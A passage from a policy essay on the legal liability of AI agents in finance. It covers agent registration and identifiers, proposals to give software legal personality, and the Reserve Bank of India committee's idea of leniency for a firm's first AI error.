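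Fraudsters will not register their agents, whatever the incentive, but they need access to banks, exchanges and shops, which can refuse any agent without a valid identifier. The system would work like the signed mandates in payments, with the cost falling on companies that register agents and businesses that check them. Honest developers of small or experimental agents might be locked out, so the checks should be lighter for agents that cannot move money.

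It is also unclear what a registration would describe if a developer replaces the model every few weeks. Any certification of the agent's behaviour would soon be out of date. A register of only the responsible company and the current version would be less ambitious but much easier to keep accurate.

Regulators have gone further with identification than with most of the other proposals:

- SEBI's 2025 framework for retail algorithmic trading in India requires algorithms to be registered with an exchange and their orders to carry an identifier. It also treats the broker as the principal and the outside provider of the algorithm as its agent.
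- The Mills Review recommends that the FCA lead a framework for agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution, according to Kirk and colleagues. In July 2026, the FCA's board had yet to decide which recommendations to adopt.
- In the United States, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill called the AI AGENT Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify technical standards for authenticating agents that deal with online platforms.

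An identifier does not establish who was at fault. It tells the victim where to send the claim.

### Legal personality for software

A legislature could make the software itself a legal person, able to own money, make contracts and be sued. This would address Shruti Rajagopalan's concern that an agent may act with no identifiable human behind it. The agent would pay damages from its own assets, so the amount victims could recover would depend on how much money somebody had given it. If a lender set up an agent with £50,000 and it caused £500,000 of losses, the victims would recover 10% of their losses.

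The lender would then escape most of the liability it has today. Kolt quotes Curtis Karnow's 1996 warning about the temptation to treat intelligent agents as independent legal entities, "thus absolving the humans involved". Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

Supporters of legal personhood for software agents can argue that companies also have limited liability, and that minimum capital, insurance and veil-piercing would protect victims. But if those protections work, the compensation comes from the people behind the agent or from their insurer, and a statute could make them liable directly. A firm that wants to separate an agent's assets from its own can already put the agent in a subsidiary.

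Punishing an agent would not deter it the way a fine deters a person or company. Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty deters a robot only if somebody has programmed its algorithm to take the penalty into account. The threat of punishment would therefore still have to influence the developer.

Legislators have mostly moved away from the idea of giving AI systems legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". In its 2020 resolution on liability, Parliament said that AI systems had no legal personality and that it saw no need to grant it. Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024.

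### Leniency for a first error

India's central bank set up a committee on AI in finance in December 2024. In its August 2025 report, the committee argued that regulators should be less severe with careful firms, because if regulators punish every mistake, developers will restrict AI so heavily that it loses much of its value (Reserve Bank of India, 2025).

Under the proposal, a firm would still compensate its customers in full. But its first failure would not automatically lead to full supervisory action if the firm had followed the prescribed safeguards. These include reporting incidents, finding their root causes, *red teaming* (deliberately trying to make the system fail), and undergoing independent audits. The supervisor would give the firm a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The leniency would not apply to repeated breaches, gross negligence, or a failure to fix known faults.

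Leniency could make firms more honest, because a firm that expects to be given time to correct a mistake has less reason to hide it the way AXA Rosenberg did.

It is hard to decide what counts as a first error. The lender whose agent approved 40 unaffordable loans made one kind of mistake 40 times. If a hundred lenders used the same agent, each could claim a first failure, even if the fault was well known by the time the last lender discovered it. Supervisors could address this by counting faults instead of loans, publishing the faults that firms report, and refusing leniency to firms that ignore a published warning.

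Full compensation also protects only customers who know they have suffered a loss. A borrower who receives an unaffordable loan may blame herself and never complain. The committee separately recommended lighter compliance requirements for AI that brings underserved people into the financial system, such as models for loans below ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000). These borrowers may be the least likely to notice an error. Any lender that wants leniency should therefore have to search its own records for everyone affected and pay them without waiting for complaints.

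The Reserve Bank of India does not appear to have adopted the proposed leniency for first errors. It issued its final guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that firms remain accountable for the outcomes of every model they use, including purchased ones, and that further requirements for AI may follow. The article mentions no such leniency, and the bank's June draft contained none. In that draft, the bank instead told firms not to use "any model that harms consumer". No lender could meet that standard if it covered every wrongly refused loan.
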